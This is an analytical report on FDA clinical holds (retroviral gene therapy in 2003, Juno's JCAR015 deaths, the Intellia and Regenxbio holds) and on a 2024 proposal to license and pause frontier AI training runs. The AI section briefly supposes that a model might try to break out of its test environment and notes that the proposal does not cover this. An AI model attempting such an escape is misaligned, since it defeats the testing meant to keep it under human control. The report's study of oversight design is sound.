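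Christof von Kalle, who analysed the children's cells, estimated for an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that about one insertion in 100,000 would land close enough to a gene called LMO-2 to activate it (*Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting*, February 2003). The children received millions of modified cells, so a child's dose may have included 500 to 1,000 with an insertion in the dangerous region. In both children with leukaemia, the virus had landed in or near LMO-2, which researchers already associated with this type of leukaemia. A third child had insertions in the same region but no sign of disease, so leukaemia probably required other mutations as well.

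### From three holds to 30

After the first leukaemia, in 2002, the FDA put on hold the three US trials that most resembled the French one. All three tested treatments for severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), and only one had begun to treat patients, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Philip Noguchi, a senior FDA gene therapy official, told the newspaper that the potential benefits of other trials still seemed to outweigh the risks.

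The FDA then consulted its Biological Response Modifiers Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. BioCentury's *FDA panel recommends lifting SCID holds* (2002) reports that the panel recommended lifting the three holds on 10 October. The panel judged the potential benefit great enough for the trials to proceed with revised consent forms, notice to ethics boards and plans to detect leukaemia early.

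Fischer reported the second leukaemia before the three trials had restarted. On 14 January 2003 the FDA extended the hold to all active US trials that used retroviruses to put genes into blood stem cells, whatever disease they targeted. This added 27 trials, for a total of 30.

The second case made coincidence a much less likely explanation, because the virus had inserted itself near the same gene in both children. Diane Wara, a member of the NIH committee, said the committee could no longer regard the event as random, as it had in December. The evidence against the 27 additional trials was less direct. They used the same kind of virus in the same kind of cell, so they could cause leukaemia in the same way, but the FDA had reviewed reports from all US retroviral trials and found no leukaemia caused by the treatment.

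That record was only partly reassuring, since the French children had seemed well for almost three years. Kohn, Sadelain and colleagues reviewed the earlier research for the American Society of Gene Therapy and concluded that animal studies had not predicted the leukaemias. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* for June 2003 list some likely reasons. In most studies the animals did not live long enough for a slow cancer to appear, and they usually did not have the disease under study. The added genes also gave cells no growth advantage, whereas in X-SCID the corrected cells multiply and the uncorrected ones do not. This last difference also suggests that most of the 27 trials were less risky than the French one.

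### Too broad, or not broad enough?

Much of the recorded criticism was about a separate request from the NIH, which in January urged researchers to stop giving patients any retrovirally modified blood cells, including mature ones. Unlike the FDA, the NIH could only recommend that trials stop, but its request still delayed or stopped some of them. Steven Rosenberg of the National Cancer Institute told the NIH committee that his ethics board had put off considering a trial using mature immune cells. His patients had advanced melanoma, which kills half of patients within a year. Carl June of the University of Pennsylvania had voluntarily stopped an HIV trial, although hundreds of patient-years of experience with similar cells had produced no leukaemia. Richard Junghans of Harvard argued that adults dying of cancer should be given the facts and allowed to choose.

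These are strong objections to a halt covering every type of blood cell. Mature cells are less likely than stem cells to persist and turn cancerous, and a patient with months to live is unlikely to survive long enough to develop a leukaemia that takes years to appear. The committee's chair, Theodore Friedmann, replied that when the NIH wrote its letter, nobody had established which type of cell was responsible. Noguchi similarly called the FDA's narrower hold prudent because "there are things going on here that we really don't understand" (quoted in Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials*, 2003).

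On 10 February the NIH committee concluded that gene transfer had been a cause of both leukaemias, but that the evidence did not justify stopping retroviral trials for other conditions. The 27 trials were still on hold, and the committee's conclusion suggests that the case for keeping all of them on hold had become weak. It does not show that the FDA was wrong to act in January, because the committee had four more weeks than the FDA to consider the data.

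Germany went further than the FDA after the first leukaemia. After an expert meeting in September 2002, no more patients there were to receive retrovirally modified cells until further notice, according to the German regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2002). The institute later reviewed the trials individually. As of June 2003, Japan was still holding its SCID trials but allowing others to proceed. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had continued to enrol children with X-SCID and had seen no leukaemias among them.

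### How the alternatives affected the terms of release

The FDA was open to exceptions from the start. In its January statement, which Third World Network reposted, it offered to consider requests to continue trials for fatal or life-threatening disorders with no viable alternative treatment. Sponsors would have to tell past and new participants about the two leukaemia cases and actively monitor those participants for signs of the disease.

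The FDA's advisory committee met again on 28 February and recommended different terms for different trials. According to California Healthline's *FDA Panel Recommends ‘Severely Restricted’ Participation in Gene Therapy Trials*, the committee wanted to restrict the two X-SCID trials to patients who had exhausted all other options, and favoured looser criteria for a trial in a related immune disorder, ADA-SCID. It recommended letting the other 27 trials resume if participants were fully informed and closely monitored. Pink Sheet's *Stem Cell Retroviral Gene Therapy Trials May Proceed On Case-By-Case Basis* adds that resumption would depend on each trial's risks and benefits.

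The strict terms for X-SCID depended on how well bone marrow transplants worked. None of the French children had a perfectly matched donor in the family, but all had potential half-matched donors. Half-matched transplants had looked unpromising when the trial began but had since improved. A baby with a suitable donor therefore had less reason to accept gene therapy's risk of leukaemia, while one whose transplant had failed might die without gene therapy. The NIH committee likewise recommended limiting X-SCID gene therapy to patients whose transplants had failed or who had no suitable donor, with exceptions reviewed individually.

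British advisers disagreed that a half-matched transplant should generally come before gene therapy, and recommended deciding case by case. At the NIH committee's June meeting, Friedmann suggested that the committee reconsider its position, and Wara proposed pooling the results of half-matched transplants. The conditions for lifting the hold therefore depended partly on disputed evidence about a different treatment.

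No sponsor could have promised that its virus would never insert itself near a cancer gene. The proposed terms therefore limited who could take that risk and required sponsors to disclose it and monitor for its effects. The advisory committee could publicly discuss the scientific question the trials shared, but the FDA still had to decide whether each trial could resume.

The FDA suspended three US SCID trials in 2005, when a third child in the French trial developed leukaemia. One of the three French children had died of the cancer, according to California Healthline's *FDA Suspends Gene Therapy Experiments After Cancers Reported*. The advisory committee again made resumption depend on what other treatments patients had. California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Resumption of One of Three Suspended Gene Therapy Experiments* reports that it recommended resuming two of the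 three trials only for patients who had not responded to reasonable alternatives such as transplants.

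## Juno's JCAR015, 2016: a hold lifted before the cause was known

In the 2003 gene therapy holds, researchers understood how the virus could cause leukaemia but could not remove the danger. In July 2016, the FDA put a hold on a leukaemia trial run by Juno Therapeutics after three patients had died of brain swelling. This time nobody had established the cause, but Juno suspected one that it could easily remove. The FDA lifted the hold after six days, and two more patients died that November.

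### The ROCKET trial

CAR T-cell therapy uses a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. Doctors collect T cells from the patient's blood, and a laboratory gives them a gene for a chimeric antigen receptor (CAR), which recognises a protein on the cancer cells. Doctors then return the modified cells to the patient, where they multiply and attack the cancer. The cells can also cause a dangerous inflammatory reaction called cytokine release syndrome, and damage to the nervous system that ranges from confusion to seizures. The deaths in Juno's trial came from cerebral oedema (swelling of the brain).

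Juno tested its JCAR015 cells in a Phase 2 trial called ROCKET. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of JCAR015*, the trial had no comparison group and enrolled adults whose acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) had returned or resisted treatment. In the Phase 1 trial, 82 percent of patients had gone into complete remission, but 29 percent had suffered severe nerve or brain effects. The FDA had put that earlier trial on hold in 2014, after two patients died of cytokine release syndrome. The Hospitalist's *CAR T-cell trial placed on hold again* (2016) reports that the FDA lifted the hold after changes to the dosing and to the rules on who could enrol.

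Before receiving the cells, ROCKET patients had chemotherapy to clear out some of their existing immune cells. At first the chemotherapy was one drug, cyclophosphamide. The protocol had always provided for adding a second, fludarabine, after a set number of patients, and Juno added it in the second quarter of 2016. Trials of two other Juno products suggested that the combination worked better, and ten Phase 1 patients had received it with no apparent extra risk.

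### Six days in July

The first patient died in May. Juno, the FDA and the trial's data monitoring committee reviewed the death, concluded that other factors made its cause unclear, and left the trial unchanged. Two more patients died around the end of June, and Juno paused the trial after the first of these deaths.

On 6 July, Juno presented its analysis to the FDA and proposed to continue with cyclophosphamide alone. The FDA put the trial on hold the same day. Juno Therapeutics' *Revised Remarks from July 7, 2016 Conference Call* (2016) lists the four documents the agency requested: a revised protocol, a revised consent form, a revised investigator brochure and a copy of the presentation it had just seen. According to Juno, which is the main source for the FDA's position, the agency did not ask for new experiments.

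On 7 July, Juno told investors about the hold and said it would submit the documents that week. The FDA had up to 30 days to review them but had promised to move faster. It removed the hold on 12 July (Juno Therapeutics, 2016).

### The case against fludarabine

Juno's main evidence was a comparison within the trial. All three deaths had occurred among the patients who received fludarabine, about a third of the total. Nobody on cyclophosphamide alone had died from the treatment, and that group's rate of severe nerve and brain effects was about what Juno expected. Juno said only that it had treated more than 20 patients, but subtracting the 12 treated after the restart from the final total of 38 gives 26. That suggests about nine patients received fludarabine and 17 did not. If fludarabine had made no difference, the chance of all three deaths falling in the smaller group would have been about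 3 percent.

There was also a plausible mechanism. In patients given fludarabine, the modified cells multiplied sooner and faster, and high fever began within a day or two of the infusion instead of after nearly a week. Hans Bishop, Juno's chief executive, compared fludarabine to a dose amplifier. Juno knew of four cases of cerebral oedema among 129 ALL patients who had received its cell products, and the only case outside ROCKET had also followed fludarabine.

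But the 3 percent figure makes the explanation look stronger than it was. Juno had examined dozens of possible factors, and with only three deaths, some were likely to fit all three by coincidence. All three patients were under 25, for example. Juno had also added fludarabine partway through the trial, so anything else that changed at about the same time could have produced the same pattern. When an analyst asked about the company's switch to making the cells itself, Mark Gilbert, Juno's chief medical officer, said the investigation had found no link to manufacturing.

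Critics pointed out that a rival, Kite Pharma, had used fludarabine without such deaths, although at a lower dose, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Juno itself was still using the drug with its other cell products. These facts suggest that fludarabine was not dangerous with every CAR T-cell therapy, but Juno's chief financial officer, Steve Harr, made the narrower claim that the problem was the chemotherapy combined with JCAR015 at that dose.

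The evidence that removing fludarabine would solve the safety problem was weaker, and Endpoints News' *Months after another lethal setback, Juno finally opts to kill lead CAR-T* calls that claim "dubious". If cyclophosphamide alone had carried a one-in-ten risk of a fatal reaction, there would still have been about a one-in-six chance of seeing none in 17 patients. Most of the roughly 50 Phase 1 patients had also received cyclophosphamide without fludarabine, and their results combined with those of the 17 made a risk that high very unlikely. But Phase 1 had shown no sign of a problem with fludarabine either, and Bishop acknowledged on the call that the Phase 1 safety results might not represent the patients in ROCKET.

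When Juno spoke to investors, it was also still waiting for autopsy results from at least one patient, and tests for infection had at least another week to run. The FDA lifted the hold five days later.

### Two more deaths

ROCKET reopened with cyclophosphamide alone, and 12 patients received JCAR015 over the next four months. Two of them, both treated in the week of 14 November, developed cerebral oedema and died on 22 and 23 November. This time Juno Therapeutics stopped the trial itself and notified the FDA, though the company called this a "clinical hold" in its press release.

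Juno abandoned JCAR015 in March 2017. It had identified changes that might have made a new trial possible, but would have had to restart from Phase 1, according to Xconomy's *After Trial Deaths, Juno Pivots and Scraps Lead CAR-T Therapy*.

*JCAR015 Experience Informs Future CAR-T Studies* (Inman, 2017) describes a fuller analysis the company presented that November. The odds of cerebral oedema were about seven times as high in patients who had received the fludarabine combination, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from just above one to 54. Patients also seemed more likely to develop oedema if they were under 30, had received no more than two earlier treatments, or had undergone intensive chemotherapy while waiting for their cells, but the evidence for each factor was too weak to rule out chance. Gilbert said the patients who developed oedema had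 all or almost all of the risk factors.

The cells had multiplied early and rapidly in the patients who died, and levels of IL-15, a protein that stimulates T cells, had risen. The barrier that keeps fluid out of the brain had broken down completely. BioPharma Dive reports that 12 of 15 patients whose leukaemia had a particular genetic signature suffered severe nerve or brain effects, including all five who died. Juno found these associations by searching the data afterwards, so they suggest possible causes but do not prove them.

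The November deaths proved that JCAR015 could kill without fludarabine, but fludarabine may still have raised the risk. On the estimates above, about three in nine patients died of oedema with fludarabine and two in 29 without it. Juno had probably removed one of several causes. A 2017 review, *Clinical development of CAR T cells*, therefore goes too far when it concludes that the November deaths ruled out the pre-treatment chemotherapy as the cause. A 2020 review, *The Advent of CAR T-Cell Therapy for Lymphoproliferative Neoplasms*, still describes the precise cause as unknown.

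### Could the restart have been safer?

The FDA could lift the hold without proof of the cause because a sponsor can reduce a risk without fully understanding it, for example by cutting the cell dose or limiting who can enrol. The 2014 hold on JCAR015 had ended with both kinds of change, but in 2016 the only change to treatment that Juno announced was removing fludarabine.

A minimum age may not have looked sensible in July. All three patients who had died were under 25, but the FDA told Juno that younger patients had generally tolerated these side effects better. A minimum age of 25 would have excluded one of the two patients who died in November. The other was 40, judging from the ages in Xconomy's *Juno Dissects ROCKET Deaths, Will Aim Better CAR-T at Leukemia* (2017).

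The case for a lower cell dose was stronger, since Juno suspected that patients' overall exposure to the cells was too high. The company had said it would need much lower doses if it went back to fludarabine. It kept the existing dose with cyclophosphamide alone because most of its safety data came from that combination. The argument was reasonable but relied on the Phase 1 results that Bishop had just questioned.

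Waiting a few more weeks for data might not have helped much. Gilbert later told Xconomy that the link with IL-15 became much stronger as Juno treated more patients, and that doctors still had no real-time test for such warning signs.

The simplest precaution would have been to space patients out, as in the FDA's example of staggered doses. The first three deaths had come about a week after treatment, so a ten-day gap between patients would probably have revealed a fatal reaction before the next person received the cells. The first November patient would still have died, but the second, treated the same week, might not have. Spacing would not have slowed the trial much overall, because it was already treating only about one patient every ten days. But some patients would have had to wait while their leukaemia progressed, and anyone planning a staged restart of AI training would also have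 to accept delays to get warning of problems.

Spacing out only the first few patients would not have been enough, since the restarted trial ran for four months before anyone died. Even 12 patients without a death would have been weak evidence against a one-in-ten risk, because at that risk a group of 12 would have no deaths more than a quarter of the time. Juno could therefore learn from the restart that it was wrong much faster than it could learn that it was right, but only through another death.

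### Patients with weeks or months to live

The best argument for the FDA's decision is that these patients were already dying. Scott Solomon, an oncologist whose clinic had been preparing to join ROCKET, told Xconomy that they would otherwise live for "weeks to months, not years". He estimated that 15 to 20 percent of bone marrow transplant patients die from the treatment, while JCAR015 killed five of 38 patients, or 13 percent. But transplants often cure the patients they work for, and nobody yet knew how long remissions after CAR T-cell therapy would last.

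A longer hold would also have harmed patients. At the pace of the restarted trial, each extra month would have kept about three patients from receiving the cells. Bishop defended the restart by saying that some patients had benefited from it.

The benefit was smaller than Phase 1 results had suggested. According to Inman, 47 percent of the 32 ROCKET patients with clearly visible leukaemia in their bone marrow went into remission, and median survival in the trial was 8.1 months. The FDA could not have known this in July, when the best available estimate of the remission rate was still 82 percent. Some patients may have had other options, such as the antibody drug blinatumomab, which produces complete remission in 40 to 50 percent of similar patients according to *Do CAR-T and Allogeneic Stem Cell Transplant Both Have a Place*. But half of the ROCKET patients had already tried it.

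On the evidence available in July, the patients' prognosis probably justified restarting the trial. It did not justify a risk that spacing could have reduced with little downside, so the FDA's decision looks weak on this point. The case for restarting also depended heavily on what patients thought they were agreeing to, since someone who believed Juno had removed the cause of the deaths would see the trial differently from someone who knew the company was still looking for it.

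The FDA had better reason to let other CAR T-cell trials continue. In July, an analyst asked Juno whether the agency might investigate the whole class, as it had in effect done with retroviral gene therapy in 2003. By then Juno had safety data on 90 patients who had received its other two products after fludarabine, and the cluster of deaths had occurred only in ROCKET. *CAR T-cells in hematologic malignancies* reports that the FDA approved Novartis's CAR T-cell therapy for children and young adults with ALL in 2017, and later approved one from Kite for adults. *Advances in Therapy of Adult Patients with Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* reports that in the main trial of Kite's treatment, 56 percent of the 55 patients treated went into complete remission and two died from its toxic effects. One of the deaths involved brain herniation, in which swelling forces brain tissue out of place.

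## Intellia and Regenxbio, 2025 to 2026: holds set off by one patient

The FDA can put a trial on hold because of a single patient, though Juno's hold followed three deaths. In October 2025 the agency stopped two trials of Intellia Therapeutics' gene-editing treatment after one man suffered a severe liver injury. In January 2026 it put two Regenxbio gene therapies on hold after a scan found a brain tumour in one child. Both times it also stopped a trial in which the company had seen no such problem. Most of what the public knows about the FDA's reasons comes from the companies' statements to investors.

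### Intellia's pause and the FDA's hold

Intellia's nexiguran ziclumeran (nex-z) is for transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart or nerves. A single infusion carries gene-editing machinery to the liver, where it disables the gene for that protein. Intellia was comparing nex-z with a placebo in two Phase 3 trials, MAGNITUDE for patients with heart disease and MAGNITUDE-2 for those with nerve damage.

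The patient in MAGNITUDE received nex-z on 30 September 2025. On 24 October, Intellia received a report that his liver enzymes had reached Grade 4, the most severe level short of death, and that his bilirubin had risen. Damaged liver cells leak these enzymes into the blood, and bilirubin is a waste product that builds up when the liver cannot clear it. The case met the protocol's criteria for pausing the trial. On 27 October, Intellia Therapeutics (2025) announced that it had stopped dosing and screening patients in both trials, although the case occurred in only one.

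The FDA put both trials on hold two days later. Intellia now needed the agency's agreement to restart, and on 6 November it was still waiting for the formal hold letter.

Intellia's stopping rule took effect quickly once the company knew about the injury, but by then 24 days had passed since the infusion, and other patients could have received nex-z in that time. Intellia estimated that more than 450 people had already received it. Neither the pause nor the hold could reverse their treatment, because a single dose permanently changes liver cells. Doctors could only watch for liver damage and treat it.

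The patient, a man in his 80s, died on 5 November. Reports conflict on the cause. Fierce Biotech's *FDA fully releases clinical hold on Intellia CRISPR gene therapy trials* links his death to the raised enzymes. According to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA releases hold on second of Intellia’s ATTR-CM gene therapy trials*, Intellia's chief executive, John Leonard, said in January that an investigation had attributed the death to an infection unrelated to the liver injury. Intellia has an obvious interest in that finding, but the case for the hold does not depend on the cause of death, because the FDA acted a week before he died, over an injury that had put him in hospital.

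This patient set off the hold, but BioWorld called his injury the "second liver case", after similar news in May. In its third-quarter results, Intellia Therapeutics (2025) said that fewer than 1 percent of all patients enrolled in MAGNITUDE had reached Grade 4 enzyme levels. That figure may understate the risk, because a third of those patients were assigned to the placebo. With about 650 people enrolled, "fewer than 1 percent" could mean as many as six cases. If all six were among the roughly 430 assigned to nex-z, the rate in that group would be 1.4 percent.

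MAGNITUDE-2 had no Grade 4 cases, but only about half of its 47 patients were assigned to nex-z. Even if their risk were also 1.4 percent, a group that small would have about a 70 percent chance of no cases. The absence of cases therefore gave the FDA little reason to treat the second trial as safer.

### Two release dates for one drug

The FDA nevertheless released MAGNITUDE-2 first. Intellia Therapeutics (2026) announced that release on 27 January and the release of MAGNITUDE on 2 March. In the second announcement, Intellia Therapeutics (2026) listed the changes it had agreed with the FDA:

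| | MAGNITUDE-2 (nerve damage) | MAGNITUDE (heart disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from hold to announced release | 90 days | 124 days |
| Closer monitoring of liver blood tests | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance on short-term steroids if liver enzymes rise soon after dosing | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusion of patients with certain liver abnormalities | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusion of patients with recent cardiovascular instability | No | Yes |
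| Exclusion of patients with an ejection fraction below 25 percent at screening | No | Yes |

Ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out. A patient with a value below 25 percent has very severe heart failure and would probably cope badly with a liver injury. The two extra exclusions therefore make sense for MAGNITUDE even if nex-z is equally toxic to the liver in both diseases.

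Intellia did not explain why MAGNITUDE took five weeks longer. One likely reason is that the FDA and the company had to agree on the heart criteria. Restarting MAGNITUDE-2 would also expose far fewer additional people to nex-z, because that trial was nearly full. Even after Intellia raised its target from about 50 patients to about 60, it had only about 13 left to enroll, and six or seven of them would get nex-z. Completing MAGNITUDE, which aims for about 1,200 patients, would mean giving nex-z to roughly 370 more.

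Intellia could make these changes without knowing why nex-z injures some livers. The changes are meant to find an injury early, treat it, and exclude the patients least likely to survive one. Counting Grade 4 cases may not show whether they work, because more frequent blood tests will also catch brief peaks that doctors would have missed before. A drop in the number of patients who have raised bilirubin or are hospitalized would be better evidence.

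### One tumour, two products

Regenxbio's two products treat related childhood diseases, RGX-111 for Hurler syndrome and RGX-121 for Hunter syndrome. In each disease, the body lacks an enzyme that breaks down certain large sugar molecules, so these molecules build up and damage the brain and other organs. Both products use an adeno-associated virus (AAV) to carry a working gene for the missing enzyme, and doctors inject them into the fluid in or around the brain.

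In January 2026, Regenxbio (2026) reported that a routine scan had found a brain tumour in a five-year-old who had received RGX-111 four years earlier. The child had no symptoms. Preliminary tests on the tumour showed that viral DNA had inserted into a chromosome and that PLAG1, a gene that can drive cancer, was overactive. This resembles the way retroviruses caused leukaemia in the French children. Regenxbio stressed that nobody had established the cause, and noted that PLAG1 is known to be prone to chromosomal rearrangements, so the tumour might have arisen without the virus.

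The FDA put RGX-111 on hold and, according to the company, extended the hold to RGX-121 because the products and their patients were similar and the risk was shared. Regenxbio's chief executive, Curran Simpson, said he was surprised that the FDA would stop RGX-121 over a "single, inconclusive incident" in a different product. He argued that more than 30 patients had received RGX-121 safely, some of them nearly seven years ago. He also argued that boys with Hunter syndrome would keep losing mental abilities while they waited.

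The weakest part of Simpson's argument is his claim that the therapies are separate. They carry different genes, but the suspected danger comes from where the virus inserts its DNA, which has little to do with the enzyme the gene produces. The FDA reasoned the same way after the first French leukaemia case. Simpson's point about the safety record is stronger, though it depends on how much can be concluded from 32 patients.

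### RGX-121 comes off hold and goes back on

In February the FDA also rejected Regenxbio's application to market RGX-121. It recommended a new study with more patients and a placebo group, according to BioSpace's *REGENXBIO’s Hunter syndrome gene therapy hit by FDA hold, stymieing resubmission plans*. Regenxbio appealed. By May the FDA had lifted the RGX-121 hold, which Regenxbio had begun calling a partial hold. In June the agency decided that the existing data were enough for the company to reapply. On 6 August, Regenxbio (2026) still expected to reapply by the end of September.

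On 24 August, Regenxbio (2026) announced a second hold on RGX-121. After the tumour in the RGX-111 trial, the company had begun scanning the brains and spines of children who had received RGX-121, and found small nodules or cysts in the spines of five. All five had received it three to six years earlier and had no symptoms. Radiologists thought the growths were probably benign, but nobody had tissue to confirm it.

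BioSpace gives the total as 48 participants, while Regenxbio had counted 32 treated patients in January, so the five are either 10 or 16 percent of the group. Neither percentage is much evidence about the drug without a figure for untreated boys, and no such figure exists because doctors do not normally scan the spines of Hunter patients. Roberto Giugliani, a geneticist quoted in the company's announcement, thinks the growths may be part of the disease.

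The brain scans showed no masses, so the August findings do not confirm the fear behind the January hold. But the company would probably not have scanned these boys' spines without the tumour in the other trial, so a hold can lead to discoveries that raise new questions. Scanning untreated boys of the same age would help to answer those questions. The investigators say they plan to keep scanning the five periodically, which will show whether the growths change but not how common they are without treatment.

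On 5 November 2026, Regenxbio (2026) reported that RGX-121 was still on hold and said it was collecting more scans and long-term data. It announced no change to the hold on RGX-111.

### How much one case can show

One tumour in ten patients suggests a risk of 10 percent, but the true risk could be much higher or lower. The table gives a standard 95 percent range for each count. The range excludes any rate that would produce a count at least that high, or at least that low, less than 2.5 percent of the time.

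| | Cases | Observed rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours after RGX-111 | 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.25% to 44.5% |
| Brain tumours after RGX-121 | 0 in 32 | 0% | 0% to 10.9% |
| The two products combined | 1 in 42 | 2.4% | 0.06% to 12.6% |
| One case in a group the size of Intellia's | 1 in 450 | 0.2% | 0.006% to 1.2% |

The one tumour seen with RGX-111 could reflect a risk to each child as low as one in 400 or as high as nearly one in two. A very high risk is unlikely for RGX-121, because none of its 32 patients developed a tumour. If the risk were 10 percent, the chance of that result would be only about 3 percent. But the chance would be 19 percent if the risk were 5 percent, and better than even if it were 2 percent, which is still a risk of a brain tumour that few parents or regulators would ignore.

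The numbers are also weak evidence that the products differ. If both carried the same risk and one of the 42 children developed a tumour, the chance that this child was one of the ten who received RGX-111 would be 10 in 42, or 24 percent, so the pattern that Regenxbio offered as reassurance would be unremarkable. The count of 32 children who received RGX-121 also overstates the evidence for its safety, because the one known tumour was found four years after treatment and the children treated more recently had not been followed for that long.

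A single case is stronger evidence that a treatment caused harm if the event rarely happens without the treatment. Suppose, for illustration, that one untreated child in 5,000 would develop a brain tumour over the same period. The chance of at least one case among 42 children would then be less than 1 percent. The viral DNA and overactive cancer gene found in the tumour make coincidence even less likely. The evidence that RGX-111 can cause tumours is therefore much better than the evidence about how often it does. This distinction also matters for a hold on AI training, because testers might see a model do something dangerous only once.

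Liver injury is harder to attribute to a drug, because infections, other medicines and heart failure can all raise liver enzymes. A single case in an elderly heart patient is therefore weaker evidence against a drug than a tumour with viral DNA in it. But Intellia had several cases and a placebo group to compare them with. It had also treated so many people that the plausible range of risk for one event reaches only 1.2 percent. That range is proportionally as wide as the one for RGX-111, but its upper end is far lower, and a regulator can decide whether patients should accept a risk of that size.

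### When the treatment cannot be undone

The case for stopping early is stronger when a treatment is permanent, because patients who receive it before the danger is clear cannot reverse it. A short hold helps more when the harm appears quickly. Nex-z's liver injury showed up within weeks, so Intellia can restart, test patients' blood often, and learn fairly soon whether the new precautions work. If a tumour takes years to appear, a company could restart and treat dozens more children before learning that restarting was a mistake. Scans would not prevent a tumour, though they might find it while surgeons can still remove it.

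The severity of the disease is a reason to allow treatment despite the risk. Boys with severe Hunter syndrome usually show clear developmental delay by 18 to 24 months of age, and Regenxbio describes treatment for the neurological damage as a significant unmet need. Children with Hurler syndrome can have a stem cell transplant, though it carries serious risks. A family with no good alternative might reasonably accept a 5 percent risk of a tumour to save a child's mental abilities, so the case for letting patients receive RGX-121 may be stronger than for RGX-111.

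That argument holds only if RGX-121 works. NeurologyLive (2026) reports that the pivotal trial's main result was a median reduction of 85 percent in the level of a sugar molecule linked to the disease. This reduction may not protect the brain, so the FDA had to weigh the treatment's risk and benefit while uncertain of both. It rejected the marketing application less than a month after Simpson warned about the harm of delay.

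More patients would reduce both uncertainties, but Hunter syndrome is rare. Ruling out a tumour risk above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 treated patients with no tumours, all followed long enough for one to appear. Regenxbio estimates that about 2,000 people worldwide have been diagnosed with the disease, so a study that size would need about one in seven of them. The FDA will almost certainly have far less evidence than that when it decides whether to lift the hold.

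## A 2024 proposal to license training runs and pause them

In August 2024, a US company could train an AI model of any size without asking permission. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposed that a regulator license the largest training runs (the computations that produce or change a model) and be able to pause them partway. The proposal specifies how a run would start and what could stop it, but gives little detail on how a paused run would restart.

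Salvador, an undergraduate at Harvard, proposed approval regulation for frontier AI, in which a company must test its product and get a regulator's permission before taking the next step. He based the scheme mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft designs, and took some principles from the FDA. He described each phase of a drug trial as needing the FDA's approval, which overstates the agency's role. His scheme would be stricter than the drug rules because no training run could start until the regulator had authorised it. The power to pause a run would only back up that licence.

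### Getting permission to train

A company would first tell the regulator, which Salvador calls the Federal AI Administration, how much computing power it planned to use. Runs of more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) would need authorisation. The regulator could also require it for a slightly smaller run, or one with an unusual design. A board of independent machine learning experts and senior officials would oversee the process for most of these projects and could reject the company's plans.

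The company would then submit a Training Authorization Application describing the model's design, training data and planned release. The application would give a timeline for each stage of training, including later reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it based on its scores. It would also forecast the model's abilities at various checkpoints, which are saved copies that the company can test while training continues.

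The forecasts would determine how strict the remaining two parts had to be. One covers safety measures, including frequent tests during training. The quickest and least demanding tests would run most often, and the full set would run at regular intervals. The safety measures should leave enough margin to remain adequate if the model turned out somewhat more capable than expected. The other part covers the security of the data centres. A regulator could certify a site in advance for models up to a certain level, depending on whether the site could keep out ordinary criminals or a hostile state.

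Salvador's main reason for regulating models before release is the risk of theft. A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it. He accepts that the scheme might at first regulate only release, and start requiring permission to train as models became more attractive to thieves.

### When the regulator could pause a run

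Companies can forecast a model's performance partly from scaling laws, which are patterns in how earlier models improved with more data and computing power. Salvador would require each forecast to include a tolerance range and supporting evidence. He admits that the available methods may miss abilities that emerge suddenly, and calls for research into the reliability of such forecasts.

At each checkpoint the company would test the model, with techniques such as extra training to bring out abilities that ordinary questions might not reveal. If a result fell outside the forecast range, the company would have to revise its later forecasts. It would not have to explain the surprise, because it might well be unable to. It could regain the regulator's confidence by making new forecasts that proved correct or by showing that the unexpected abilities were no great concern. If the new forecasts pointed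 to a significantly more capable model, the company would have to strengthen its safeguards and security.

The board could pause training if the model was far ahead of its forecast, or if the company would probably not have won authorisation had it submitted its revised forecasts at the start. As an example of the first case, Salvador describes a model that matches the best in existence only a third of the way through training and that the company expects to improve substantially.

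Neither ground requires proof that the model is dangerous. Both resemble the FDA's power to stop a trial for lack of information, because if a model far exceeds its forecast, the company doesn't understand it as well as it claimed. But a model could perform exactly as forecast and still try to break out of its test environment. Salvador wants tests that would detect emerging risks, yet he doesn't make such behaviour a ground for a pause. He also doesn't say that the board could pause a run because the company had dropped a required safeguard.

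### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The best existing model solves 50 of the 100 tasks on a hacking test. The company forecasts that its own model will solve 30 at the first checkpoint, a third of the way through training, and 50 by the end. The tolerance range for the first checkpoint is 25 to 35.

The board approves safeguards adequate for a finished model scoring up to 62. It would not have authorised the run if the company had forecast a final score above 70. If the first result is outside the range, the company adds 20 points to that result to get a new forecast of the final score.

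| Score at first checkpoint | Forecast for finished model | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 50 (unchanged) | Continue |
| 40 | 60 | Continue with the revised forecast |
| 46 | 66 | Continue with stronger safeguards and security |
| 52 | 72 | Pause |

A score of 52 would satisfy both grounds for a pause. With two thirds of its training left, the model would already be better than the best existing one, and the new forecast of 72 would be too high for the board to have authorised the run.

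The decision would be harder if the company gave its revised forecast as a range of 62 to 82. Most but not all of that range is above 70, and Salvador doesn't say whether the board should judge by the middle or the top. Using the top would make sense if the main worry were theft, since a company can't recover a model after someone has copied it.

A real application would also cover many tests. If a company forecast 20 results, each with a 95 percent chance of falling within the predicted range, and the misses were independent, there would be a 64 percent chance of at least one miss. Salvador is therefore right to treat an ordinary miss as a reason to revise the forecast and to reserve pauses for extreme cases.

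### What happens after a pause

Salvador leaves the decision to pause to the board's discretion and gives no procedure for it. He doesn't say whether the company would get a warning or written reasons, how long a pause could last, how quickly the regulator would have to answer a request to restart, or whether the company could appeal. The FDA has rules on each of these points, though sponsors dislike some of them.

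Time limits on a pause would matter a great deal to an AI company. Salvador says that training a frontier model typically takes several months. In the FDA's pilot study, the median length of the holds that ended within a year was 111 days, and a pause that long could nearly double the length of a training run. Salvador also says that no company's lead in the field lasts more than a year.

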